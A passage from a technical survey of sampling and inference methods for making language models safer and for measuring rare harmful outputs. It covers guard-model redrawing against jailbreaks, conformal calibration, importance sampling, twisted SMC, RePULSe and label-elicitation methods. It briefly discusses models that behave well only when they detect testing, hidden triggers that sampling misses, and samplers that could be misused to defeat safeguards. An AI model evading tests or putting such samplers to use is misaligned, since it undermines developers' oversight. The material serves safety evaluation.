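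This method suits rules that a program can check. In one experiment, researchers generated molecules, written as strings, and excluded five kinds of fragment linked to toxicity and other problems. No output broke the rules, and the method produced over 3.5 times as many new, valid and non-toxic molecules as earlier diffusion models.

The method has also been applied to harmful language, but its guarantee doesn't hold there. The guarantee requires a convex constraint, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable states is also acceptable. Harmlessness isn't convex, because averaging the probabilities behind two harmless sentences can make a harmful one the most likely. There is also no exact rule for harmlessness, so the method can at best satisfy a classifier. Finally, the method corrects one draft to the closest acceptable text rather than sampling from the posterior.

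### Leaving safe answers alone

A chat model's answers are usually safe already, and changing them may make them less helpful or coherent. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, therefore limit how often their method changes an answer that would have been safe anyway. A small network uses the language model's internal state to estimate V, the probability that the model will finish the current answer safely. V is c for a hard constraint. The sampler draws a token and accepts it if V is at least a threshold v. Otherwise it tries another, and if a fixed number of candidates all fail, it takes the one with the highest V.

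The limit follows from a short argument. Take a prompt that the unfiltered model answers safely with probability p, and suppose that V is exact. When V first falls below v, the answer has less than a v chance of ending safely. So among the answers for which this ever happens, safe ones are at most v/(1 − v) times as probable as unsafe ones. The unsafe ones have total probability at most 1 − p, and all safe answers together have probability p. The share of safe answers that the filter would change is therefore at most

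v/(1 − v) · (1 − p)/p

When p = 0.9, at most 11 per cent of safe answers are affected if v = 0.5, and less than 3 per cent if v = 0.2. When p = 0.3 and v = 0.5, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so it provides no guarantee for prompts where the model is usually unsafe.

An exact V would also block every unsafe answer, because V is either 0 or 1 once the answer is complete. But the output would still not follow the posterior, because the filter masks tokens by a learned rule and treats all those above the threshold alike.

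Since in practice V is only an estimate, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal calibration*, which uses held-out examples to keep an error rate on new cases below a chosen limit, provided the new cases come from the same source. With 999 held-out safe answers and a limit of 5 per cent, the program would choose the highest threshold that at most 49 answers ever fall below. The measured rate of needless changes closely followed the chosen limit.

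The experiments tested three small models on three datasets of sensitive or harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers judged harmless in one comparison, with standard errors of two to three percentage points. Controlled decoding multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV).

| Dataset | No steering | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Limit on needless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
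| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The filter removed roughly half to three-quarters of the harmful answers, but its limits were very loose. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it could interfere with 85 per cent of the answers that were already safe. The comparison also set λ to 0.2, so controlled decoding could raise one token's probability relative to another's by at most 22 per cent. In fairer comparisons over many settings, the filter stayed closer to the original model's answers than the other methods did at similar levels of safety, and its answers were about as helpful.

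Two of the three models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were instruction-tuned, and Llama's developers had also trained it to refuse harmful requests. Chat models can therefore probably still benefit, although the figures above are given by dataset, not by model. Another weakness is that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the answers used to train V and judged the harmlessness of the final answers.

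Puzzlingly, the filter kept 94.5 per cent of answers harmless on HH-RLHF even with random noise added to V that varied twice as much as V's estimates. Einbinder and colleagues interpret this as robustness, which is possible because a weak signal can add up over many tokens. A run with purely random scores would show how much of the gain depends on V.

The comparison did not include rejection sampling. With a model that is safe 84 per cent of the time, rejection sampling takes about 1.2 attempts on a typical prompt and never changes an answer that passes. However, the system must wait for the complete answer before showing any of it to the user. Rejection sampling is the obvious baseline for models that are usually safe, while more elaborate samplers are more useful for prompts that nearly always produce harmful answers.

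### Redrawing one claim at a time

Jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, are such a case. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks an answer as the model writes it. Its sampler uses a *guard model*, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, and works as follows.

1. Let the language model write until it reaches a likely end of a claim, such as a full stop or a new line.
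2. Have the guard check the answer so far.
3. If the guard objects, delete the last claim and write it again. Otherwise continue.
4. If the sampler makes no progress, add random changes to the language model's internal state so that it writes something different.

Without the random changes in step 4, this procedure does not in general sample exactly from the posterior, although Kang and colleagues claim that it does. Redrawing a claim rescales the probabilities of that claim alone, so the procedure has the same bias as masking. The published proof mistakenly multiplies the probability of each series of rejected attempts by an extra factor, which cancels the rescaling.

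The error matters for safety. If an answer to a dangerous request begins with "Sure, here are the steps", the guard may accept this opening because it contains nothing harmful yet. The sampler can then redraw the first instruction many times, but it never goes back to change the opening. A Markov chain with suffix resampling could discard the opening and write a refusal instead.

The sampler also comes with a certificate, an upper bound on the average risk of its answers to new prompts. The program computes this bound by running the sampler on calibration prompts of the same kind and averaging the guard's risk scores. For example, an average of 0.02 on 200 prompts gives a bound of about 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. The bound applies to the average over many prompts and gives little information about any one answer.

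Kang and colleagues tested six methods on two collections of harmful requests, adding text optimised to make the language model comply. Redrawing claims gave the lowest risk, and the other methods included a safety reminder in the prompt and best-of-10. Redrawing took about 7 seconds per answer, or less than 5 when the guard stored its earlier calculations, while best-of-10 took more than 40. The language models were Llama-3.1-8B and a 13-billion-parameter version, although Meta released no Llama 3.1 model of that size.

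The risk scores and the certificate are both based on the same guard that steers the sampler, so a harmful answer that the guard misses counts as safe in the sampling, the evaluation and the bound. The attacks targeted only the language model, but a real attacker could also try to deceive the guard. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that future requests may not resemble the calibration set, because attackers keep inventing new prompts.

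### Fewer false claims or fewer answers?

Calibration can also set the condition for a posterior. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (listed in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML as *Conformal Steering of LLMs via Posterior Sampling*) uses it to reduce factual errors. The method divides an answer into claims, and another language model rates its confidence in each one, given those before it. The answer's score is the product of these ratings, so three claims rated 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.68. The constraint φ is 1 if the score reaches a threshold t and 0 otherwise.

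If the scores were perfectly calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.9 would ensure that at most 10 per cent of answers contained a false claim. Real scores are less reliable, so the method sets the threshold t using examples whose errors are known.

For some prompts, none of the model's answers pass. To handle these, the prior becomes a mixture that returns "I don't know" with probability β and samples from the language model otherwise. These abstentions always pass and count as correct. With β = 0.1, the method abstains 18 per cent of the time on a prompt for which half the model's answers pass, and 69 per cent of the time if only 5 per cent pass.

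The calibration then runs as follows, where α is the highest acceptable share of answers with a false claim.

1. Draw 20 answers for each of n calibration prompts, score them and check them for errors.
2. For each possible t, compute how often the posterior would return a wrong answer to each prompt. If 8 of the 20 answers pass and 2 of those are wrong, the risk is (0.9 × 2/20) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 8/20), or about 20 per cent.
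3. Raising t can remove a correct answer before a wrong one, which makes the risk go up. To be cautious, replace each risk with the highest value at that threshold or any stricter one.
4. Add up the risks over all prompts, add 1 for the unseen prompt and divide by n + 1. Choose the lowest t for which the result is at most α.

For a new prompt, the program draws 20 answers, discards those that fail and picks at random from the rest, with the abstention weighted as above. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the calibration prompts, the chance of a false claim is at most α on average, however poor the confidence scores are. For a sampler that targets the exact posterior, such as a Markov chain, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration answers per prompt.

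The experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model than those in the toxicity tests. It wrote biographies of 682 people and attempted 500 competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o supplied the confidence scores used in the constraint, and the newer GPT-5.4 labelled the errors, using the person's Wikipedia article for each biography. OpenAI made both models. The share of answers without errors met the target at every level tested.

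The comparison method, a conformal filter that Mohri and Hashimoto published in 2024, deletes doubtful claims from a finished answer. Deletion works badly in mathematics, where later steps depend on earlier ones. Once the target for error-free answers reached 60 per cent, the filter left a large share of solutions incomplete. Posterior sampling lost fewer solutions, and those it returned were more often complete as the target rose.

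The results for biographies were mixed. When the posterior sampler gave an answer, GPT-5.4 rated it more complete and helpful than the filtered version. When the ratings included abstentions, the filter did better. The biographies the sampler wrote were also slightly less likely than the filter's to be entirely free of errors. Much of the safety at strict targets therefore came from answering less often. If the model rarely produces a correct biography of someone, conditioning can't supply the missing knowledge, and saying "I don't know" is the only way to meet the target.

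## Can they find and measure rare harmful outputs?

Ordinary testing draws outputs from a model and counts the failures, which works badly when failures are rare. If the probability of failure is one in a million, a test of a million draws has a 37 per cent chance of finding none. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below one in a million takes about three million draws without a failure. A model with a failure rate of one in a million would fail about a thousand times in answering a billion prompts.

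Samplers can search for harmful outputs directly if the constraint requires harm instead of forbidding it. Let φ(x) be 1 if the output x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The posterior p(x)φ(x)/Z then contains only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the model produces them, and Z is the probability of a harmful output. A Markov chain can find harmful outputs by sampling from this posterior, but even a perfect chain would not show how often the model produces them, because Z cancels out of the acceptance ratio.

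### Recovering the true probability

*Importance sampling* fills this gap. It draws outputs from a distribution q that favours failures, then gives each one the weight p(x)/q(x) to undo the favouring. If q can produce every failure, the weighted average is correct:

Z = Σ p(x) φ(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · φ(x)

Suppose a model fails once in a million draws, and q makes every failure a million times as likely relative to the other outputs. About half of the draws from q are then failures. If 1,000 draws contain 500 of them, and each failure counts a millionth as much as an ordinary output, the estimate is

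500 × 10⁻⁶ / (500 × 10⁻⁶ + 500 × 1)

or about one in a million. Dividing by the total weight means that q's own normalising constant isn't needed. With independent draws, the standard error is about 6 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 250 million draws for the same precision.

The ordinary outputs matter as much as the failures, because the failure rate is a share of all outputs. If q favoured failures by a factor of a billion, only about one draw in 1,000 would be an ordinary output, and the estimate would depend heavily on how many were drawn. If there were none, the formula would give a failure rate of 100 per cent. A sampler built only to find failures is therefore poorly suited to measuring how often they occur.

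### Rare answers to random prompts

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) combined importance sampling with a Markov chain. Wu and Hilton were concerned about models that behave well in testing but fail on rare inputs, perhaps because an attacker chose the input or because the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

In their setting the prompt is random and the model always gives its most likely next token. The prior p(x) is a known distribution over prompts, with each token drawn independently, and the goal is to estimate how often the model answers with a particular token t. Let M(x) be the model's raw score for t after the prompt x. *Metropolis-Hastings importance sampling* draws prompts from the tilted distribution

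q(x) = p(x) exp(M(x)/T) / Z_T

where a smaller T favours high-scoring prompts more strongly and Z_T is the normalising constant. The score gives the chain a direction to follow. A change that moves t from the thousandth most likely answer to the tenth is progress, although a hard constraint would treat both prompts as equally useless.

Each step changes one token.

1. Pick a random position and compute the gradient of M there, which gives a rough prediction g(v) of how each replacement token v would affect the score.
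2. Draw a replacement with probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(g(v)/T). Call the new prompt x′.
3. Accept or reject x′ by the Metropolis-Hastings rule with q as the target, which corrects for errors in the gradient's predictions.

After the burn-in, each recorded prompt has the weight p(x)/q(x) = Z_T exp(−M(x)/T). The average of exp(−M(x)/T) under q is 1/Z_T, so the chain's own samples supply the missing constant. The estimated probability of t is the sum of exp(−M(x)/T) over the recorded prompts that produce t, divided by the same sum over all recorded prompts. (The formula in the paper's text is right, but its pseudocode has the weight upside down.)

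Wu and Hilton tested the method on three tiny transformers, with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of prompt, including random English words, strings of hexadecimal digits, and "He screamed:" followed by capital letters. For each kind, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts and normally chose 256 answer tokens with measured probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could then use about 65,000 prompts, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The Markov chains used 50% more prompts for burn-in.

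The comparison included three other methods. Independent-token importance sampling also tilts the prompts but draws each token separately, so it needs no Markov chain. The other two do not search for prompts that produce t. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the score of t and the highest score. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits the model's last internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can recombine 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

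The table gives the average loss, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
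| Independent-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis-Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The Markov chain was the best method for the largest model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which a method that draws each token separately cannot capture. The estimates were still rough, though. On a second measure, based on squared errors of the logarithm, the chain was typically off by a factor of about 5 for the four-layer model, compared with about 14 for the constant guess. Accuracy also varied greatly between kinds of prompt, with losses from 0.55 to 2.30 on that model.

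The estimates would probably be less accurate in real tests. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew, and such data may not exist for a real rare failure. They also tuned T on more common tokens. The reference values for the rarest tokens are also uncertain, because a token with probability one in a billion appears only about four times in 2³² prompts.

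Importance sampling can only count failures that it finds. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model with a hidden trigger could present the same difficulty, and a chain that never found the trigger would give an estimated failure rate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that extrapolate from the model's internal state, although these did worse in the experiment.

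### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

A single answer token is a poor stand-in for harm, since developers could block it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, keep the prompt fixed and study complete outputs. They sample by suffix resampling, which physicists call *transition path sampling* and use to study rare changes in molecules.

The model was TinyStories-8M, which has 8 million parameters and writes children's stories. One experiment estimated how often it produces text that is very hard to read. The score f(x) was the automated readability index, which rises with the average length of words and sentences. A value of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five to six, and 14 to a university student. A second experiment used the log-probability of the text as the score. Every output continued the same prompt by 100 tokens.

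For a bias λ, the chain samples from a distribution proportional to p(x) exp(−λf(x)). Negative λ favours high scores f(x), and positive λ favours low ones. Since all the outputs have the same length, the acceptance rule for suffix resampling needs no length factor. Dorman and colleagues began with a weak bias and strengthened it in ten stages, so that each stage started from text already close to its target.

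Using many biases also solves the problem of scale. Strongly biased chains visit extreme texts, weakly biased ones visit ordinary texts, and the stages between them overlap. To combine the samples, the researchers treat them as draws from one mixture and give each text the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−λⱼ f(x)) / Zⱼ

where αⱼ is the share of samples drawn with bias λⱼ and Zⱼ is the normalising constant for that bias. The constants are unknown, but each one must equal the average of exp(−λⱼ f(x)) over the model's ordinary outputs, which the weighted samples can estimate. This gives as many equations as unknowns, and a program adjusts the constants until all the equations agree. The model's probabilities cancel, so the readability experiment needs only the texts and their scores.

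Dorman and colleagues compared this method with ordinary sampling when both used about 400 million tokens per score. Ordinary sampling produced 4.2 million stories, none with a readability score outside the range of the training data. The chains reached well beyond that range and gave estimates for texts several orders of magnitude rarer, with much narrower confidence intervals relative to the size of the estimate.

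The most extreme estimates are less reliable than those intervals suggest. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of these estimates by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues claim only that they are probably of the right order of magnitude. The researchers also discarded samples from biases where parallel chains disagreed, which left about 7 million of the 8 million samples. This check cannot detect a kind of text that every chain missed. Geyer describes the same weakness in comparing chains from different starting points.

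Reading the rare outputs also showed that many of the hardest texts to read were long runs of one syllable rather than sophisticated prose. One story, for example, repeats "ru" more than 50 times. The model gave these texts fairly high probabilities, although nothing similar would appear in its training data. Counting repeated tokens could therefore provide a quick warning while the model is still writing, whereas the readability index needs complete sentences.

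The method needs no access to a model's weights, and a large developer could process the number of tokens it requires. Dorman and colleagues estimate that the same analysis of Google's Gemini would use about one second of Gemini's total processing, but that covers only a few scores on one prompt. They suggest combining their method with that of Jones and colleagues (2025), who extrapolated the rates of rare behaviours in the production models Claude 3 and 3.5 from a small set of test prompts to a much larger set of deployment prompts.

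Choosing the score is a harder problem for safety testing. Readability changes gradually, so the chain can move towards extreme values in small steps, but a harmfulness score may be zero for nearly every output, leaving no intermediate values to guide the chain. Dorman and colleagues recommend substituting a smoother score that correlates with the harm, such as one from a reward model. The importance weights can still recover the right probability, but if some kinds of harm score low on the substitute, the chain may never reach them.

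### Predicting which beginnings turn out badly

Sequential Monte Carlo, which copies promising partial texts and drops the others, has a related difficulty, because a story that will turn toxic may look harmless for most of its length. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to judge partial texts early. Its output for a partial text s, the *twist* ψ(s), estimates c(s), the average of φ over the model's possible completions of s.

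Suppose one ending in 100,000 is toxic at the start of a story, but one in 1,000 is toxic after a quarrel begins. An exact twist would rise by a factor of 100 at the quarrel, and the sampler would copy that story many times. When a token y extends s, the sampler multiplies the particle's weight by

p(y | s)/q(y | s) · ψ(sy)/ψ(s)

where q is the distribution that proposed the token. At the last token, the true φ replaces the twist. The intermediate twists cancel, like other intermediate scores in SMC, so as long as they are positive, training errors only make the estimate of Z noisier.

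Zhao and colleagues train the twist with a *contrastive* method, rather than training a classifier as FUDGE does. The method raises the twist on the beginnings of target texts and lowers it on beginnings that the current twist makes too likely. Target texts are scarce when the behaviour is rare, so training can use approximate ones, drawn by the sampler itself and weighted by the true φ.

One experiment used TinyStories-33M with the opening "Once upon a time, there was a". A story counted as toxic if a classifier gave it a more than 99 per cent chance of being toxic, and rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Weighting ordinary samples without resampling usually found no toxic stories. Resampling with the learned twists gave nearly exact samples with enough particles. When the twists were also used to choose each token, this took orders of magnitude fewer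 particles, and resampling made little difference.

### Is the sampler close to its target?

The same paper introduces a test of sampler quality based on upper and lower bounds on log Z. Each run of SMC with K particles gives an estimate Ẑ whose average over many runs is Z. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z, which gives the lower bound.

For the upper bound, the researchers place one exact sample from the target among the particles. The sampler keeps a copy of this sample at every resampling step and generates the other K − 1 particles as usual. Including the exact sample raises the estimate, so the average of log Ẑ is at least log Z.

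In the Sunday invitation example, the true log Z for the four replies is log 0.48, or −0.73. If the sampler draws complete replies from the unmodified model, each weight is the reply's politeness score.

| Number of replies per run | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.37 | −0.36 | 1.02 |
| 2 | −1.02 | −0.55 | 0.47 |

The bounds tighten as K grows. The gap between them is at least the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences, in both directions, between the sampler's output and the target. A small gap therefore shows that the sampler is close to its target, which can't be established by watching a Markov chain stabilize.

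Researchers can also use an accurate estimate of Z to evaluate other samplers. Zhao and colleagues did this for toxic stories, using a soft target equal to p(x) times the classifier's probability that x is toxic. The table compares single draws from four samplers, where q is the sampler's distribution and π is the target. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and DPG trains q to minimise KL(π ‖ q), as Khalifa and colleagues do.

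| Method | KL(q ‖ π) | KL(π ‖ q) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |

PPO has the lowest value in the first column, which is the divergence it minimises. But the second column matters more in a search for failures, because KL(π ‖ q) is large when the sampler rarely produces some kind of text that is common in the target. The contrastive twists and DPG score lower, and so better, than PPO in that column. A tester who relied on PPO could find many toxic stories and still miss a whole type of them.

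A developer who wants to show that harm is rare needs an upper bound on Z, which requires an exact harmful sample. Rejection sampling could supply one in the toxicity experiment, but not for a failure that happens once in a trillion draws. The lower bound is still available, but it can only show that a failure has at least a certain probability, and it will also be low if the sampler misses most of the harmful texts.

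### Training against the failures

Ordinary reinforcement learning, like ordinary testing, can miss rare bad responses, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad response only after the model has produced it. As training succeeds, bad responses appear less often and the model gets fewer corrections. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with RePULSe, a method that trains a second language model to find the bad responses.

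The second model aims at the distribution

σ(x) ∝ p(x) exp(−βr(x))

where p is the current version of the main model, r is the reward and a larger β favours bad responses more strongly. This is the RLHF optimum with the sign of the reward reversed. Because σ depends on p, the search keeps moving to whatever bad responses the main model is still fairly likely to give. Each round of training runs as follows.

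1. Draw responses from the second model, and weight them by σ(x) divided by the second model's probability for x.
2. Use them to move the second model closer to σ, with a version of the contrastive method that favours covering many kinds of bad response.
3. Draw responses from the main model and apply an ordinary reinforcement-learning update to raise its average reward.
4. In the same update, lower the main model's probability of the weighted bad responses. A number α sets how strongly.

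In a small demonstration, DistilGPT2 wrote two tokens after "This man is a". An output counted as bad if it contained a word from a fixed list, mostly swear words. This setup let the researchers calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

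The larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with responses of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with responses of up to 100. Training used 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. The researchers read examples to choose a reward threshold for each model, −5 for the smaller and −7 for the larger, and counted any response below it as bad. They plotted the share of bad responses against the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

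With the smaller model, RePULSe gave a better average reward than the alternatives when the probability of bad outputs was low, but it had no clear advantage at higher probabilities. With the larger model, it improved the trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad outputs more generally. The alternatives included a version that searched for bad responses with the main model itself, so using a second model for the search seems to account for part of the gain. RePULSe draws twice as many samples per update, so the researchers gave it half as many updates. It also appeared to resist adversarial prompts better, but that test used only ten.

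These results concern failures that are uncommon rather than extremely rare. The researchers estimated the share of bad responses by ordinary sampling, drawing 50,000 responses from each trained version of the smaller model and 10,000 from each version of the larger one. If none of 10,000 responses is bad, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. Importance sampling or twisted SMC could test whether the improvement extends to rarer failures. As with the guard in C-SafeGen, the researchers used the same reward model to guide the search and evaluate the result.

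RePULSe also needs enough training. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, training took longer to converge, and ordinary reinforcement learning with twice as many updates did better. Zhao and colleagues expect that a model that starts with very few bad outputs may give the second model too little to learn from, so it is unclear whether the method would help with the largest current models. A sampler that finds harmful outputs well can also be misused to defeat a model's safeguards, so a developer who trains one has to keep it as secure as any other harmful model.

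## Can Gibbs sampling make a model's answers consistent enough to serve as labels?

The reward models and guard models behind these methods learn from examples, usually labelled by people. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. On harder tasks, human labels contain mistakes that a model can learn to imitate, and a model can also learn to write wrong answers that look right to people. One alternative is to have a pretrained model label the examples, in the hope that it has learned more than its answers to single questions suggest.

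Any one answer may be unreliable, but related answers constrain each other. A model that labels "Polaris is the brightest star in the night sky" false should also label "The North Star is the brightest star in the night sky" false. A sampler can use these constraints by treating a set of answers as the state of a Markov chain and redrawing one answer at a time.

### Searching for labels that predict one another

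Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *Internal Coherence Maximisation* (ICM), which searches for such a set instead of sampling one. Each example is a claim xᵢ, such as a proposed solution to a mathematics problem, and needs a label yᵢ, true or false. ICM looks for the labels with the highest value of

U = α · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I

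The sum is the *mutual predictability* of the labels. For each term, the program puts the other examples and their labels in the prompt and reads off the model's probability for the label yᵢ. I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Without I, the search can end up giving every example the same label, because that makes every label easy to predict.

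The search uses *simulated annealing*, which resembles a Metropolis chain whose temperature T falls as it runs.

1. Label eight examples at random.
2. Pick an example, labelled or not, and give it the label that the model considers most likely given all the others.
3. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent labels for the two examples involved and keep the best combination.
4. Compute the change Δ in U. Accept the new labels if Δ is positive, and otherwise accept them with probability exp(Δ/T).
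5. Lower T and go back to step 2.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama models on new examples after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. In Alpaca, the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA claims | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
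| Alpaca comparisons | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The reference labels are the correct labels for the first two tasks and labels from single human annotators for Alpaca. ICM also did well at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task that people find hard. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, as was training with the correct labels, while human annotators were right 60 per cent of the time.

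Wen and colleagues then trained an assistant from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained only on ICM labels. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model produced the scores, so they measure agreement with the company's existing standards.

ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a user who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, as expected, because nothing in the task revealed the preference. Wen and colleagues conclude that people still have to check whether the model interprets a concept as intended.

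### A leak in the consistency checks

The TruthfulQA result is weaker than it looks. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule used for this dataset depends on the correct labels. It lets two claims share a label only if they really are both true or both false. If the correct labels for four claims are true, true, false and true, the rule allows only that pattern and its exact reverse. That leaves 2 of 16 possibilities, so labeling one obvious claim settles the other three. Anthropic's summary of the method describes a different rule, which forbids two different answers to one question from both being correct.

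Much simpler methods also came close to ICM. On Alpaca and GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues had the model label each example separately, removed contradictions and fine-tuned on the result. The fine-tuned model did nearly as well as one trained on correct labels. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then collapsed to about 46 per cent, although Wen and colleagues had confirmed the settings. These benchmarks therefore provide little evidence that mutual predictability is what makes the labels good.

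### Redrawing each answer given the others

Choi and colleagues criticize the ICM objective itself. It multiplies the probability of each answer given all the others, but this product is not the joint probability of the answers, even if the model's predictions are perfectly consistent.

Suppose two claims mean the same thing, and the model assigns a probability of 0.68 to both being false, 0.30 to both being true and 0.01 to each mixed case. Mutual predictability, the product of each label's probability given the other, is (0.68/0.69)², or 0.97, for two false labels and (0.30/0.31)², or 0.94, for two true ones. These scores are close, although the first pair is more than twice as probable under the model. A Gibbs sampler with these conditionals would visit the two pairs in the right proportions, but it would move between them slowly. Starting from two false labels, it would take about 140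 redraws on average to reach two true ones.

Their method, *Large Language Gibbs*, works as follows.

1. Answer all the questions once in the ordinary way.
2. Pick a question.
3. List all the other questions with their current answers in random order, and put the chosen question last.
4. Draw a new answer from the model's probabilities, then go back to step 2.

Choi and colleagues show when the chain's stationary distribution equals q, the distribution you get by answering the questions in a single pass, in random order. Two conditions are enough if every answer always has a positive probability.

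- The probability the model gives to the other questions and answers does not depend on their order.
- The probability of a complete set of answers, averaged over all orders that end with a given question, is the same whichever question that is.

If the first condition holds, step 3 gives the exact conditional distribution of the chosen answer among sets written with that question last. If the second also holds, those sets have the distribution q, so each redraw is a true Gibbs step for q.

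Real models violate both conditions because they are sensitive to order, often giving more weight to the last items in a prompt. Their conditionals are therefore incompatible, like BERT's, and the chain settles on a compromise between them. If the conditions did hold, a single pass would give the same distribution with less computation, and the chain would be unnecessary. The case for the method therefore depends on the hypothesis that a model's knowledge shows more clearly when it predicts one answer from many others than when it writes all the answers in one pass.

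### The results with 64 claims

Choi and colleagues tested this on 256 questions each from TruthfulQA and GSM8K, with four claims per question. They ran the chain on 16 questions (64 claims) at a time. They discarded the first 640 redraws, then recorded all the answers after every 64 redraws until they had 25 sets, and labeled each claim by majority vote. For the one-pass methods, they also took a majority vote over 25 passes. The table gives the share of correct labels for two pretrained models without instruction training, Llama-3.1-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo-3-32B.

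| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama | TruthfulQA, OLMo | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim alone | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.533 | 0.604 |
| One pass, fixed order | 0.714 | 0.696 | 0.757 | 0.783 |
| One pass, random order | 0.720 | 0.706 | 0.792 | 0.803 |
| ICM without consistency checks | 0.701 | 0.709 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| Large Language Gibbs | 0.744 | 0.776 | 0.888 | 0.869 |

Gibbs sampling had the highest accuracy in every column. The comparison with ICM is less informative than it seems, because Choi and colleagues removed ICM's consistency checks. This stopped the leak, but it also removed ICM's protection against giving everything the same label. Without the checks, ICM did worse than one pass in random order in three of the four cases.

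One pass in random order is the better comparison, and Gibbs sampling beat it by 2 to 10 percentage points. Extra computation does not explain the difference. With Llama, raising the number of passes from 25 to 100 left accuracy at 0.728 on TruthfulQA and 0.799 on GSM8K. These runs took 16 minutes on TruthfulQA and 27 on GSM8K, while Gibbs sampling took 9 and 36. More context made Gibbs sampling more accurate. On GSM8K with Llama, its accuracy rose from 0.710 with 4 claims at a time to 0.786 with 16 and 0.888 with 64.

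For instruction-tuned versions of the two models, the advantage over one pass in random order shrank to about two points or less, and it disappeared on GSM8K with OLMo. The method therefore seems most useful for pretrained models, which answer single questions badly.

The GSM8K scores can't be compared directly with those of Wen and colleagues, who tested a fine-tuned model on one new solution at a time. The Gibbs sampler is given four solutions to the same problem together and can compare them. Choi and colleagues did not train a model on their labels, 11 to 26 per cent of which were wrong. The effect of such errors depends on their pattern. Wen and colleagues found that ICM labels worked better as examples in a prompt than correct labels with the same number of errors added at random.

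### Finding out what a model assumes

A similar chain can reveal a model's background assumptions. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) took this method from psychology experiments with people, as the study of BERT's priors did. To find out what GPT-4 assumes about how long men live, Zhu and Griffiths repeated two steps.

1. Tell GPT-4 a man's current age d, and ask it to predict his total lifespan h.
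2. Draw a new age at random between 1 and h, and use it in the next question.

If GPT-4 reasons like a Bayesian, step 1 draws h from p(h | d), and step 2 draws d from p(d | h). Together, the two steps form a Gibbs sampler for the pair, so in the long run the predicted lifespans follow the prior p(h), the model's distribution over lifespans before it learns anything about the man.

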